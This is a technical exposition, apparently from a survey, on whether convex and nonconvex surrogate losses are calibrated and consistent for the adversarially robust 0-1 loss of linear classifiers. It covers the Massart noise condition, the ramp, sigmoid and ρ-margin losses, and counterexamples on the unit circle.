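Using their own definition, Meunier and colleagues also prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated in the adversarial setting when classifiers can be arbitrary measurable functions. Under their convention, the function that is 0 everywhere is no longer a bad classifier at η = 1/2, because it predicts +1 throughout the ball around x. Their proof instead uses functions that take both positive and negative values in the ball and shrink towards 0. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through x also takes both signs near x. Later work, including *Adversarial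 Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), cites Meunier and colleagues for the corresponding statement about consistency.

Their second reservation is that it is premature to study calibration within a restricted class, because its link to consistency is unclear even without an adversary. This is a reasonable objection to positive results, since a calibrated loss may still be inconsistent for linear classifiers. It is a weaker objection to negative results, because a loss that is not calibrated is also inconsistent, as in the example with x = (0.5, 0).

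### An earlier bound for proper losses

*Monge blunts Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018) gave a negative result about adversarial training with proper losses before the theorem of Bao and colleagues. A proper loss applies to an estimate of the label probability, and its expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability. Using it with a classifier requires a link function that relates scores to probabilities. Each proper loss has a canonical link, unique up to scaling and adding a constant, which comes from the derivative of the loss's minimum expected value with respect to the true probability. For the log loss, the canonical link is log(u/(1 − u)), where u is the estimated probability, and combining the two gives the logistic loss.

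Their adversary has a set of transformations of the input space, which need not be small movements. They compare the learner with a "blunt" predictor, which gives every input a probability of 1/2. For the logistic loss, the blunt predictor has a score of 0 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The adversary wins if it can keep the learner's best adversarial loss close to this value.

The main theorem gives a sufficient condition. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the loss is logistic. If, after some transformation, no classifier in the class has a mean score on the positive examples that exceeds its mean score on the negative ones by more than D, then every classifier in the class has an adversarial loss of at least log 2 − D/4. For D = 0.2, this bound is about 0.643. For canonical losses, the adversary can look for the best transformation without knowing which loss the learner uses.

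Bao and colleagues describe Cranko and colleagues' work as showing that no canonical proper loss can minimise the robust 0-1 loss, and they note that this agrees with their own theorem because such losses are convex. But Cranko and colleagues proved a lower bound on the surrogate loss under a sufficiently strong adversary, and their theorem does not compare the robust errors of the classifiers that come close to minimising that loss. In the example with x = (0.5, 0), the positive and negative examples coincide, so D = 0 and the bound is 0.693. The bound holds for both θ = (0, 1), which has a robust risk of 1, and θ = (1, 0), which has a robust risk of 1/2.

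Minimizing a loss can also lead to the right classifier when the minimum loss is high. In the earlier example with η = 0.7 and γ = 0.3, the logistic risk cannot fall below 0.611, yet every classifier whose logistic risk is within 0.033 of that minimum has the lowest possible robust risk.

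## How the result depends on label noise

Every convex margin loss fails at inputs where both labels are equally likely. But the logistic loss passed the robust test in the earlier example with γ = 0.3, where one label had probability 0.7. The failure therefore comes from inputs with very noisy labels, and we can calculate how noisy the labels have to be for each loss to fail.

### The Massart condition

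A distribution satisfies the Massart noise condition with parameter ξ, a number between 0 and 1, if

|2η − 1| ≥ ξ

at almost every input. The left side is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. With ξ = 0.2, for example, the more probable label has a probability of at least 0.6 everywhere. One can also picture the data as starting with the more probable label at every input, after which noise flips each label with a probability of at most (1 − ξ)/2. This probability may vary from input to input. With ξ = 1 there is no noise.

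*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) uses the condition to study how many examples a learner needs. If a class of limited complexity, such as halfspaces, contains the best possible classifier, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on n examples gives an expected excess error of order 1/√n in the worst case, where η can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. If the condition holds with a fixed ξ > 0, the order improves to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

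In their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues apply the condition to robust calibration. They keep the definition of calibration but require it only for values of η with |2η − 1| ≥ ξ. The requirement at η = 1/2, which no convex loss can meet, then drops out. The other requirement, that every score up to γ have a higher surrogate risk than the best attainable score, remains only for η of at least (1 + ξ)/2. For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, they prove that

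- the hinge loss with any shift β ≥ 0 is calibrated under the condition for every ξ > 0;
- the logistic loss is calibrated under the condition for every ξ > tanh(γ/2).

### Where the logistic loss starts to pass

The conditional logistic risk is lowest at the score log(η/(1 − η)), and it rises steadily on both sides of that score. If the best score is greater than γ, every score up to γ has a higher risk than some attainable score, so the loss passes. If the best score lies between 0 and γ, minimising the loss leads to a classifier that the adversary can defeat. The loss therefore passes exactly when

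log(η/(1 − η)) > γ, or equivalently η > 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

Since 2/(1 + e^(−γ)) − 1 = tanh(γ/2), this is the threshold in the theorem. The threshold cannot be lowered, because at η = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) the best score is exactly γ, which still counts as an error for both labels.

For γ = 0.1, the threshold is η ≈ 0.525. At η = 0.52, the logistic risk is lowest at a score of 0.08, where the robust risk is 1, although 0.48 is attainable. At η = 0.55, the logistic risk is lowest at a score of 0.20, which is robust. But the logistic risk is 0.6881 at that score and 0.6894 at a score of 0.1, so a classifier is sure to be robust only if its logistic risk is within about 0.0013 of the minimum.

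Adversarial training uses the logistic loss shifted by γ. The slope of its conditional risk at a score of α is

−η/(1 + e^(α − γ)) + (1 − η)/(1 + e^(−α − γ)).

The best score exceeds γ if this slope is still negative at α = γ, where it equals −η/2 + (1 − η)/(1 + e^(−2γ)). The condition is therefore

η/(1 − η) > 2/(1 + e^(−2γ)).

For γ = 0.1, the condition is η > 0.524, so the shift hardly narrows the range of failing values. When γ is small, both thresholds are approximately 1/2 + γ/4.

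The same method works for the squared loss, which is not in the theorem. Bao and colleagues calculate that its best score with a shift of β is (1 + β)(2η − 1), so the loss passes when 2η − 1 > γ/(1 + β). The table gives the value that η must exceed for each loss.

| γ | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic, shifted by γ | Squared | Squared, shifted by γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
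| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.594 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

A much larger shift would help the logistic loss more. With γ = 0.1 and a shift of 5, the threshold is about 0.5003. Scores between −1 and 1 then fall on an almost straight part of the curve, so the loss behaves almost like the hinge loss.

### Why the hinge loss fails only at η = 1/2

With inputs in the unit ball and weights of length 1, no score exceeds 1 in size, so no margin goes past the kink of the hinge loss. Its conditional risk is then linear in the score:

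C(α) = 1 + β − (2η − 1)α.

At η = 1/2 the line is flat, so all scores are equally good. At any η above 1/2 it slopes downwards, so the best score is the largest available, ‖x‖. This score is robust whenever any score at x is. The best non-robust score is γ, and its excess hinge risk is (2η − 1)(‖x‖ − γ), which is positive.

At η = 0.51, the best logistic score is 0.04, close to the decision boundary. For an input of length 0.5, the best hinge score is 0.5, the largest a classifier can give that input. The best logistic score reflects how uncertain the label is, whereas the best hinge score is extreme even when the two labels are almost equally likely.

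### The length of the weights matters

If the weights have length B instead of 1, a score must exceed Bγ to be robust. The best logistic score is still log(η/(1 − η)), so the threshold on η for the unshifted logistic loss rises to 1/(1 + e^(−Bγ)). For γ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.731 when B = 10 and 0.993 when B = 50. The unshifted hinge loss has its kink at a score of 1, so it fails even without label noise when B ≥ 1/γ.

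Adversarial training shifts the loss by Bγ, which makes a large difference for such weights. The kink of the hinge loss moves to 1 + Bγ, outside the band. For the logistic loss, the threshold condition becomes η/(1 − η) > 2/(1 + e^(−2Bγ)). The right side is always below 2, so the threshold for η stays below 2/3 for weights of any length.

If adversarial training may also choose the length, a short argument gives the failing values of η for every nonincreasing convex loss φ with a slope of −k < 0 at 0. A convex function never runs below its tangent, so φ(m) ≥ φ(0) − km. The worst margins for the two labels are θ·x − γ‖θ‖ and −θ·x − γ‖θ‖. Inserting them gives

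conditional supremum risk ≥ φ(0) + k[γ‖θ‖ − (2η − 1)θ·x].

Suppose η > 1/2. If θ is not robustly correct at x, then θ·x is at most γ‖θ‖, so the bracket is not negative and the risk is at least φ(0). The loss passes if some other θ has a risk below φ(0). When (2η − 1)‖x‖ > γ, a short θ in the direction of x has a risk below φ(0). Otherwise no θ does, and the risk gets arbitrarily close to φ(0) as θ shrinks towards zero in any direction, including directions perpendicular to x.

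With γ = 0.1, η must exceed 0.6 for an input of length 0.5 and 0.75 for one of length 0.2. The Massart condition alone is then not enough for any ξ below 1, because it does not restrict the length of the inputs. An unrestricted intercept solves this problem because, when θ = 0, the score equals the intercept, which the adversary cannot change. A small positive intercept then brings the risk below φ(0) for every η > 1/2. For linear classifiers with free weights and a free intercept, adversarial training with the logistic loss therefore fails only at η = 1/2, as it does with the hinge loss.

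### No common tolerance near η = 1/2

With weights of length 1 and no intercept, as before, the hinge loss has a positive tolerance δ at every input and every η other than 1/2. But the tolerance (2η − 1)(‖x‖ − γ) shrinks to zero as η approaches 1/2, while the excess robust risk of a non-robust score does not. For an input of length 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.008 at η = 0.51 and 0.0008 at η = 0.501. In both cases, a score within the band has an excess robust risk of more than 1/2. No single positive δ works for all these values of η, so uniform calibration fails.

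Bao and colleagues calculate the calibration function for inputs of length at least γ + ρ, where ρ is any positive number that leaves such inputs in the unit ball. The function is 0 for ε up to 1/2 and 2ρ(ε − 1/2) for larger ε. The excess robust risk can exceed 1/2 only where one label's probability is at least as large as that excess, which keeps η away from 1/2. A small hinge excess therefore rules out a robust excess well above 1/2, but not one of 1/2.

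The Massart condition removes the problem at η = 1/2, but the tolerance still shrinks to zero as the length of x approaches γ. The theorem therefore establishes calibration but not uniform calibration. The corrigendum defines the calibration function under the condition with an infimum over all inputs, which is zero for the hinge loss, but the proof uses only inputs of length at least γ + ρ. If the data contains no inputs with lengths between γ and γ + ρ, the excess conditional hinge risk is at least 2ξρ/(1 + ξ) times the excess conditional robust risk. With ξ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, the robust excess is at most 7.5 times the hinge excess.

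Linear bounds of this kind also hold in other settings. The thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that the supremum hinge loss has no non-trivial bound valid for all distributions, but has a linear one under the Massart condition, for both linear models and neural networks. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives linear bounds for convex losses when classifiers are unrestricted. These bounds depend on the noise left after an optimal attack, which a later section explains.

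### What the condition requires of data

Suppose η varies continuously over a connected region of inputs and takes values on both sides of 1/2. If the data has positive density throughout the region, some of it has η arbitrarily close to 1/2, so the Massart condition fails for every ξ > 0. The condition can hold only if η jumps across 1/2 or a strip with no data separates the region where one label is more likely from the region where the other is.

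Two overlapping normal distributions are enough to violate the condition. One of Bao and colleagues' synthetic datasets has two equally common classes, normally distributed around (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3) with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The label probability η takes every value between 0 and 1, but it changes so quickly near the boundary that only about one example in a million has η between 0.475 and 0.525. Violating the condition on so little data may not matter much. In simulations on this dataset, described in the next section, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error.

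The condition is hard to check on real data. Most datasets contain each input only once, with a single label, which gives almost no information about η at that input. Estimating η therefore requires using labels from nearby inputs and assuming that η changes little between them. This assumption is least likely to hold near a jump in η. A later section covers label noise on image benchmarks.

### Low noise does not guarantee consistency

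In the earlier one-dimensional example, the shifted hinge loss was lower for the worse classifier even though there was no label noise. The same can happen when some linear classifier has no robust error. Let γ = 0.1, and suppose 90% of the data lies at (0.11, 0.9) and 10% at (0.11, −0.9), all with label +1. The classifier θ = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.11 on every example, so it has no robust error, and its average hinge loss is 0.89. Among weights of length 1, the average hinge loss is lowest, at 0.27, for a θ of about (0.15, 0.99), which misclassifies the smaller group even without an adversary. Shifting the loss adds the same constant to both averages, so their order doesn't change. The condition holds here with ξ = 1, but large margins on the bigger group lower the average hinge loss by more than the errors on the smaller group raise it.

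Bao and colleagues remark that convex losses are consistent under the assumptions of a theorem by Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, one of which is that some linear classifier has zero robust error. The example meets that assumption, so the assumption alone does not make the hinge loss consistent when the weights have length 1. If the weights can have any length, adversarial training can bring the loss to zero in this example with θ = (100, 0), whose worst margin is 1.

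With some label noise, allowing the weight vector to have any length does not always solve the problem, even without an adversary. In *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015) consider inputs spread evenly over a disc, where the best possible classifier is a halfspace. They flip labels with a small fixed probability, but only in some sectors of the disc. These sectors include points that are far from the best boundary but close to a slightly rotated one. A flipped label adds more hinge loss the farther it is from the boundary, so the rotated boundary has a lower average loss than the best one. They show that for any scaling of the hinge loss and any positive bound on the flipping probability, there is a distribution of this type on which minimising the hinge loss is not consistent.

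Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that whichever convex loss is used, its minimiser does no better than guessing on some distributions with Massart noise, even though all inputs keep a minimum distance from the true boundary. If this distance exceeds γ, the true halfspace makes robust errors only on flipped labels, so the failure extends to robust error. When every label flips with the same known probability, minimising a suitable convex loss gives a nearly optimal halfspace for data with such a minimum distance, because the loss can be adjusted in advance for the average effect of the noise. This adjustment isn't possible under Massart noise, because the flipping probability can vary between inputs and the learner does not know it.

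## Nonconvex losses that are calibrated

Some nonconvex margin losses are calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss of linear classifiers at every label probability, including η = 1/2. Bao and colleagues proved this in the same paper as the negative theorem and gave a criterion for finding such losses. Unlike the convex losses that are calibrated under the Massart condition, these losses need no restriction on the data.

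### The criterion

Their positive theorem covers losses φ that are bounded, continuous and nonincreasing, and whose conditional risk ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) is quasiconcave in α for every η. A function is quasiconcave if, on every interval, it is nowhere lower than at the lower of the two ends. It may rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise, so its graph has no valley. Under these assumptions, φ is calibrated if and only if

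φ(γ) + φ(−γ) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with γ < α ≤ 1.

In other words, the even part must be strictly larger at γ than at any score beyond γ. Scores above 1 do not matter, because inputs lie in the unit ball and weights have length 1. The theorem is consistent with the negative result because a convex function that never increases is either constant or unbounded, and a constant loss fails the criterion.

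The proof uses the even part, E(α), which is symmetric about 0 and quasiconcave, so it never increases as the score moves away from 0. Suppose the criterion holds, and let x be an input with norm greater than γ.

At η = 1/2 the conditional surrogate risk is E(α)/2. Every score in the band |α| ≤ γ has a risk of at least E(γ)/2, while the robust score ‖x‖ has a lower risk, E(‖x‖)/2. Every risk in the band therefore exceeds the minimum by at least (E(γ) − E(‖x‖))/2 > 0, as calibration requires.

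For η > 1/2, the conditional risk can be rewritten as

C(α) = (1 − η)E(α) + (2η − 1)φ(α).

Calibration now has to exclude all scores up to γ. Among the attainable scores, E is lowest at ‖x‖, so the first term is no smaller at any other score than at ‖x‖. The second term is at least (2η − 1)φ(γ) for scores up to γ, and φ(γ) is greater than φ(‖x‖) because E decreases from γ to ‖x‖ while φ(−α) does not, so φ(α) must decrease. The gap is again positive, and the case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

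Conversely, suppose E(γ) ≤ E(α) for some α > γ. Since E never increases beyond γ, E(γ) = E(α). For an input of length α with η = 1/2, the score γ then attains the minimum surrogate risk, but its robust risk is 1.

The argument uses quasiconcavity only at η = 1/2. Awasthi and colleagues call this weaker assumption "quasi-concave even". Under it, they extend the positive result to some nonlinear classifiers, using the uniform definition of calibration. For linear classifiers with unit-length weights and no intercept, meeting the criterion does not give uniform calibration, because the gap at η = 1/2 shrinks to zero as the length of x approaches γ, just as it did for the shifted sigmoid loss.

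### What the shape of the loss does

Rearranged, the criterion compares two changes in the loss:

φ(γ) − φ(α) > φ(−α) − φ(−γ).

The left side is how much the loss falls when a classifier moves its score from γ out to α and the label agrees. The right side is how much the loss rises for the same move when the label disagrees. At an input where both labels are equally likely, the classifier should make the move, because a score near zero is an error for both labels. With a convex loss, the rise is at least as large as the fall. A calibrated loss has to be flatter where the prediction is wrong than where it is correct, so that at such an input an undecided score has a higher expected loss than a firm prediction of either label.

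Bao notes in his slides that with a convex loss, predictions move towards 0 as η approaches 1/2. If the conditional risk is quasiconcave instead, its minimum is always at one end of the attainable range, so the best score jumps from −‖x‖ to ‖x‖ when η rises past 1/2.

### The ramp and sigmoid losses need a shift

The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1, and is constant outside that range. Shifted by β, its value at margin α is (1 − α + β)/2, clipped to [0, 1]. The sigmoid loss with the same shift is 1/(1 + e^(α − β)).

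Neither the ramp loss nor the sigmoid loss is calibrated when β = 0. The ramp loss is then (1 − α)/2 at α and (1 + α)/2 at −α, so the two values add up to 1 at every score. The two sigmoid values also add up to 1. When both labels are equally likely, each loss therefore has the same expected value at every score, as the hinge loss does for scores between −1 and 1, even though neither is convex. Meunier and colleagues prove that losses of this type, a constant plus an odd function, are also not calibrated when classifiers can be arbitrary measurable functions. Bao's slides list the ramp loss as an example of a calibrated nonconvex loss, which is true only with a suitable shift.

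For the sigmoid loss, any β > 0 works. The slope of its even part at a positive score α is s(α + β) − s(α − β), where s(t) = e^t/(1 + e^t)² is the steepness of the sigmoid at distance t from its centre. The sigmoid flattens with distance from its centre, and α + β is farther from zero than α − β, so the slope is negative and the even part decreases for all α > 0.

The ramp loss has a stricter condition on the shift β, which must be between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. For β below 1, the even part of the loss stays at 1 + β until the score reaches 1 − β, then falls because the loss for the wrong label has reached its maximum of 1. This flat stretch must end by γ, so β must be at least 1 − γ. For β above 1, the loss is at its maximum for both labels at all scores up to β − 1. This flat stretch must also end by γ, so β must be at most 1 + γ. For γ = 0.1, the ramp loss is calibrated only for shifts between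 0.9 and 1.1.

### The ρ-margin loss

A third loss needs no shift. The ρ-margin loss, which Awasthi and colleagues study, is

min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)).

The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every wrong prediction, falls linearly as the margin grows from 0 to ρ, and is 0 for larger margins. At a positive score, the loss for the wrong label is exactly 1, however far the score is from the boundary. The even part is 1 + max(0, 1 − α/ρ), and the criterion holds whenever ρ is greater than γ. The ramp loss with β = 1 is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2.

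With γ = 0.1, the even parts compare as follows:

| Score α | Ramp or sigmoid, β = 0 | Ramp, β = 0.5 | Ramp, β = 1 | Sigmoid, β = 0.5 | ρ-margin, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.245 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.244 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.240 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.231 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.195 | 1.0 |

The last three columns satisfy the criterion, but by very different amounts. At an input of length 0.5 whose two labels are equally likely (η = 1/2), a classifier is guaranteed to be robust if its surrogate risk is within 0.4 of the minimum for the ρ-margin loss, within 0.1 for the ramp with β = 1 and within 0.0066 for the sigmoid. These figures are comparable because all three losses take values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's figure is so small because the loss is nearly linear on scores between −1 and 1, and a linear loss has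 the same risk at every score when η = 1/2.

The squared loss can be modified similarly, by capping it at 1 for negative margins and setting it to 0 for margins above 1. Its even part at a score α between 0 and 1 is then 1 + (1 − α)², which decreases over the whole interval. Bao and colleagues include a modified squared loss of this kind among their examples.

### Two inputs that separate the losses

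A small dataset shows the practical difference. Let γ = 0.1. Half of the data lies at (0.5, 0), where both labels are equally likely, and half lies at (0, 0.5), always with label +1. The lowest possible robust error is 25%, because any classifier gets at least half of the data at the first input wrong. A classifier reaches this minimum if its boundary is more than 0.1 from both inputs and the second input is on the positive side.

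The hinge and logistic losses are both minimized at θ = (0, 1). This gives the second input the largest possible margin, and a nonzero score at the first input would not reduce either loss. The boundary then runs through the first input, and the robust error is 50%. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.5 is minimized at θ ≈ (±0.45, 0.89). The scores then have magnitudes of about 0.22 at the first input and 0.45 at the second, so both predictions are robust and the robust error is 25%. The ramp loss with β = 1 has the same minimizers.

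The sigmoid with β = 0.5 does not. Turning the boundary away from the first input lowers the sigmoid's risk very slightly there but raises it more at the second input, so the minimum is at θ = (0, 1), as with the hinge loss. The sigmoid is still calibrated, because calibration is defined one input at a time and does not guarantee consistency for linear classifiers, as the next section explains.

### Adversarial training with these losses

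Bao's slides leave minimax surrogates, the kind that adversarial training minimises, to future work. For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, the criterion is already enough to determine whether the minimax versions of the losses above are calibrated, because taking the worst perturbation of a nonincreasing loss only shifts its argument by γ.

Adversarial training with the plain sigmoid loss is therefore calibrated for every γ between 0 and 1, although the margin for error is small. With γ = 0.1, the margin is 0.0014 at an input of length 0.5 whose two labels are equally likely. With the plain ramp loss, adversarial training is calibrated only if γ is at least 1/2, because the shift γ has to be at least 1 − γ.

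Taking the supremum helps the ρ-margin loss the most. Its supremum loss equals 1 whenever the adversary can cause an error, and is below 1 otherwise. A score in the band therefore has a loss of exactly 1 for both labels, while a robust score has a loss below 1 for one of them. This holds for every positive ρ, so ρ no longer has to exceed γ. The length of the weights doesn't matter either, because whether the supremum loss is below 1 depends only on whether the worst margin is positive, and rescaling the weights doesn't change that. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the supremum ρ-margin loss is also calibrated for neural networks with one hidden layer.

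### When the classifier may abstain

The right shape for a loss depends on whether a score near zero counts as an answer or an abstention. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) studies linear classifiers that can abstain, for a penalty, when the score is near zero. It proves that convex losses are still not calibrated in this setting, and that losses with a quasiconcave conditional risk are not either. A quasiconcave risk is lowest at an end of the attainable range of scores, so minimising it favours answering, even at inputs where abstaining would incur a smaller expected penalty.

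A suitable loss therefore needs a conditional risk that dips around zero for noisy inputs, with barriers between the dip and the firm predictions on either side. The paper proposes a shifted double sigmoid loss and a shifted double ramp loss, each of which descends twice instead of once. The evidence that they meet the calibration conditions is empirical, and the training experiments use a synthetic dataset.

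### What the simulations can show

Bao and colleagues compared convex and nonconvex losses on two synthetic datasets and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

On one synthetic dataset, made up of the two normal distributions around (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error, as expected. For any θ of length 1, the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and only its mean depends on θ. A higher mean lowers both the robust error and the average of every nonincreasing loss, so the same classifier, θ ≈ (0.71, 0.71), minimises them all. Its robust error at γ = 0.1 is about 0.06%. Any difference between a calibrated and an uncalibrated loss on this dataset would therefore come from optimisation or sampling.

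One figure shows a more striking contrast. When a classifier is trained with a nonconvex loss, 1.2% of the points are vulnerable to the adversary, compared with 10.4% when one is trained with a convex loss. The choice of loss can therefore matter a great deal for a linear classifier, but the figure doesn't establish that calibration is the reason. A bounded loss also limits the influence of points far on the wrong side of the boundary, and such points can lead training with a convex loss to a bad classifier even without an adversary.

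Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two digits in each of nine pairs from MNIST. They first reduced each image to two numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. The perturbation radius was γ = 0.1, and all four losses they compared used a shift of β = 0.5.

The results do not favour calibration. The sigmoid loss, which is calibrated at this shift, had a higher robust error than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs. The ramp loss is not calibrated at this shift, since β would have to be between 0.9 and 1.1. The appendix to the corrigendum confirms this by deriving a calibration function for the ramp loss that is zero for every ε up to 1/2 when β is below 1 − γ. Calibration fails for coin-toss inputs with lengths between 0.1 and 0.5, where the even part equals 1.5 at every attainable score.

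Comparing the ramp loss with the hinge loss does not help much either. With β = 0.5, the ramp loss is exactly half the hinge loss at every margin between −0.5 and 1.5, and halving a loss does not change which classifier is best. The two losses therefore rank classifiers differently only because of examples with margins outside this range. With weights of length 1 and inputs in the unit ball, those are examples misclassified by a distance of more than 0.5. Even for these the difference is limited, since at a margin of −1 the ramp loss is 1 and half the hinge loss is 1.25. If the ramp loss does better on some pair, this is probably because it penalizes these badly misclassified digits less.

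The sigmoid is not a strong test case because it too is fairly close to a straight line between margins of −1 and 1, where its steepness at this shift varies only from 0.15 to 0.25. On the dataset with two inputs, minimizing the hinge loss, the ramp or the sigmoid with β = 0.5 gives the same non-robust classifier. The table shows only how four losses perform at one shift and one radius, on images reduced to two dimensions. It is neither evidence against the theorem nor evidence that calibrated losses lower robust error on real data. A more informative experiment would include a loss that satisfies the criterion by a large amount, such as the ρ-margin loss or the ramp with β near 1, and would vary how many inputs have η near 1/2.

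### The price of giving up convexity

Without convexity, the average loss of a linear classifier can have local minima or flat regions where training stops.

The dataset with two inputs has such a trap. Suppose gradient descent on the ρ-margin loss, with ρ = 0.5 and weights of length 1, starts from θ = (0.6, −0.8). The second input has a margin of −0.4, where the loss is constant at 1, so this input contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient descent therefore raises only the first input's score, from 0.3 towards 0.5, and θ turns towards (1, 0), with the gradient shrinking as it gets there. With small steps, the second input never reaches a positive margin, and the robust error stays at 75%. From the same start, the hinge loss leads to θ = (0, 1) and an error of 50%. The ρ-margin loss has the better minimum, but gradient descent reaches it only from a suitable starting point.

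This weakness is tied to the property that makes the loss calibrated. The loss must change less between −γ and −α than between γ and α, so its average slope is smaller over the first range, where predictions are wrong, than over the second, where they are right. The ρ-margin loss is the extreme case, since misclassified examples contribute no gradient. The sigmoid is never completely flat, but a version steep enough to be useful comes close. For example, at a coin-toss input of length 0.5 with γ = 0.1, the loss 1/(1 + e^(10(α − 0.3))) has a tolerance of 0.37, compared with 0.0066 for the ordinary sigmoid shifted by 0.5. But at a margin of −0.5, its slope is about 0.1% of its steepest value.

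The tolerance also depends on the loss's parameter. Any positive shift makes the ordinary sigmoid calibrated, but for the same input its tolerance peaks at about 0.011 with a shift near 1.3 and falls to 0.0008 with a shift of 5. The ρ-margin loss without a shift has the largest tolerance when ρ equals the length of the input. For an input of length 0.5, the tolerance is 0.4 at ρ = 0.5, but only about 0.05 at ρ = 0.11 and 0.04 at ρ = 5. The best ρ therefore differs between inputs of different lengths, but a single loss uses the same ρ for all of them.

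The permitted shifts also depend on the scale of the weights. If θ has length B, the band extends to Bγ, so the ramp loss needs a shift between 1 − Bγ and 1 + Bγ, as long as the attainable scores reach beyond the band. If B varies during training, a fixed shift can move into or out of the calibrated range. Fixing the length avoids this, and so does adversarial training with the ρ-margin loss. The flat region remains, however, so the gradient is zero on any example that the adversary can push well past the decision boundary.

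## Why calibration does not guarantee consistency for linear classifiers

Calibration concerns one input at a time, but a linear classifier uses the same weight vector for all inputs. In the earlier dataset with inputs (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), a weight vector θ of length 1 gives a score of 0.5 at the first input only if θ = (1, 0), and at the second only if θ = (0, 1), so no θ gives both. Training must therefore balance the losses at the two inputs, and the result depends on how large the loss is at scores that are not the best for either. Calibration does not determine how much higher the conditional risk of a non-robust score must be, so training can still favour a classifier with unnecessarily high robust error.

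### The withdrawn claim

In 2020, Bao and colleagues stated that a calibrated loss is consistent for every distribution, citing a theorem by Steinwart. They left out the theorem's assumption of minimisability. Awasthi and colleagues pointed out the omission in 2021 and proved that the claim is false for linear classifiers. In their corrigendum, Bao and colleagues add the missing condition and say that calibration does not immediately imply consistency.

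The same confusion affected an experiment in the 2020 paper, which plotted the excess robust error during training. For the calibrated losses, this error tended to zero. According to Awasthi and colleagues, the lowest attainable risks used to compute these curves were wrong, because the calculation assumed that a classifier with the lowest overall risk also has the lowest conditional risk at every input.

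### A counterexample on the unit circle

Awasthi and colleagues spread the inputs evenly around the unit circle and set γ = √2/2 ≈ 0.707. The label is +1 in the first and fourth quadrants and −1 in the third. In the second quadrant, it is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4. Each classifier is θ = (cos t, sin t), so the only parameter to learn is the angle t, in radians.

An input x with label −1 has the same margin as the opposite point −x with label +1. We can therefore move every negative example to the opposite point on the circle and label it positive. The first quadrant then holds 8/16 of the data, the second 1/16, the third none and the fourth 7/16.

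The margin of a point is now the cosine of its angle to θ, and it exceeds γ when that angle is below π/4. So each classifier is robustly correct on the quarter of the circle centred on its direction. The first quadrant is the quarter with the most data, so the best classifier has angle π/4 ≈ 0.785 and a robust error of 50%. A classifier with angle t between −π/4 and π/4 has robust error 17/32 − t/(8π).

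No margin exceeds 1, so the average hinge loss is a constant minus the average margin. This loss is lowest when θ points towards the mean of the moved data, which is proportional to (7, 1). This gives t = arctan(1/7) ≈ 0.142 and a robust error of 0.526.

The example depends on the asymmetric noise. Without it, all angles from −π/4 to π/4 would tie at a robust error of 50%, and the hinge loss would be lowest at t = 0. The flipped labels raise the robust error at every angle in this range except π/4, which becomes the only optimum. But they move the minimum of the hinge loss only from t = 0 to t = 0.142.

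A similar calculation works for any continuous margin loss φ. Let D(a) = φ(−a) − φ(a), the difference in loss between being wrong by a distance a and being right by the same distance. Rotating θ slightly has the same effect as rotating the data the other way, so the average loss changes only through the edges of the quadrants, where the density of the moved data jumps. For t between 0 and π/2, the slope of the average loss is proportional to

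7·D(sin t) − D(cos t).

Setting this to zero gives the minima below.

| Loss | Calibrated at this γ? | Angle t | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, shifted by 0.2 | no | 0.142 | 0.526 |
| Logistic, shifted by 0.2 | no | 0.141 | 0.526 |
| Sigmoid, shifted by 0.2 | yes | 0.132 | 0.526 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | yes | 0.142 | 0.526 |
| Ramp, shifted by 0.92 | yes | 0.077 | 0.528 |

Awasthi and colleagues found nearly the same values for the hinge, logistic and sigmoid losses by simulation. For the ramp loss they report an angle of 0.129, which fits a shift of 0.2 instead of the 0.92 they state. At this radius the ramp loss is not calibrated with a shift of 0.2, but it is with 0.92, and its minimum is then even farther from π/4.

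### No continuous margin loss is consistent

At t = π/4 the sine and cosine are equal, so the slope is proportional to 6·D(γ). If the loss is lower at a margin of γ than at −γ, the slope is positive, and some smaller angle has a lower average loss. A continuous loss can therefore have its minimum at π/4 only if φ(−γ) = φ(γ). The robust 0-1 loss is not continuous, and its average has a corner at π/4, where the slope is undefined.

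Awasthi and colleagues obtain the same condition for every γ between 0 and 1 by changing the width of the noisy region. A loss that is consistent at every radius would therefore have to satisfy φ(−a) = φ(a) for all a below 1. Such a loss has the same value for a correct prediction as for an incorrect one with a margin of the same size. If the upper half of the circle has label +1 and the lower half −1, the average loss is the same for every θ, although the robust error changes with θ.

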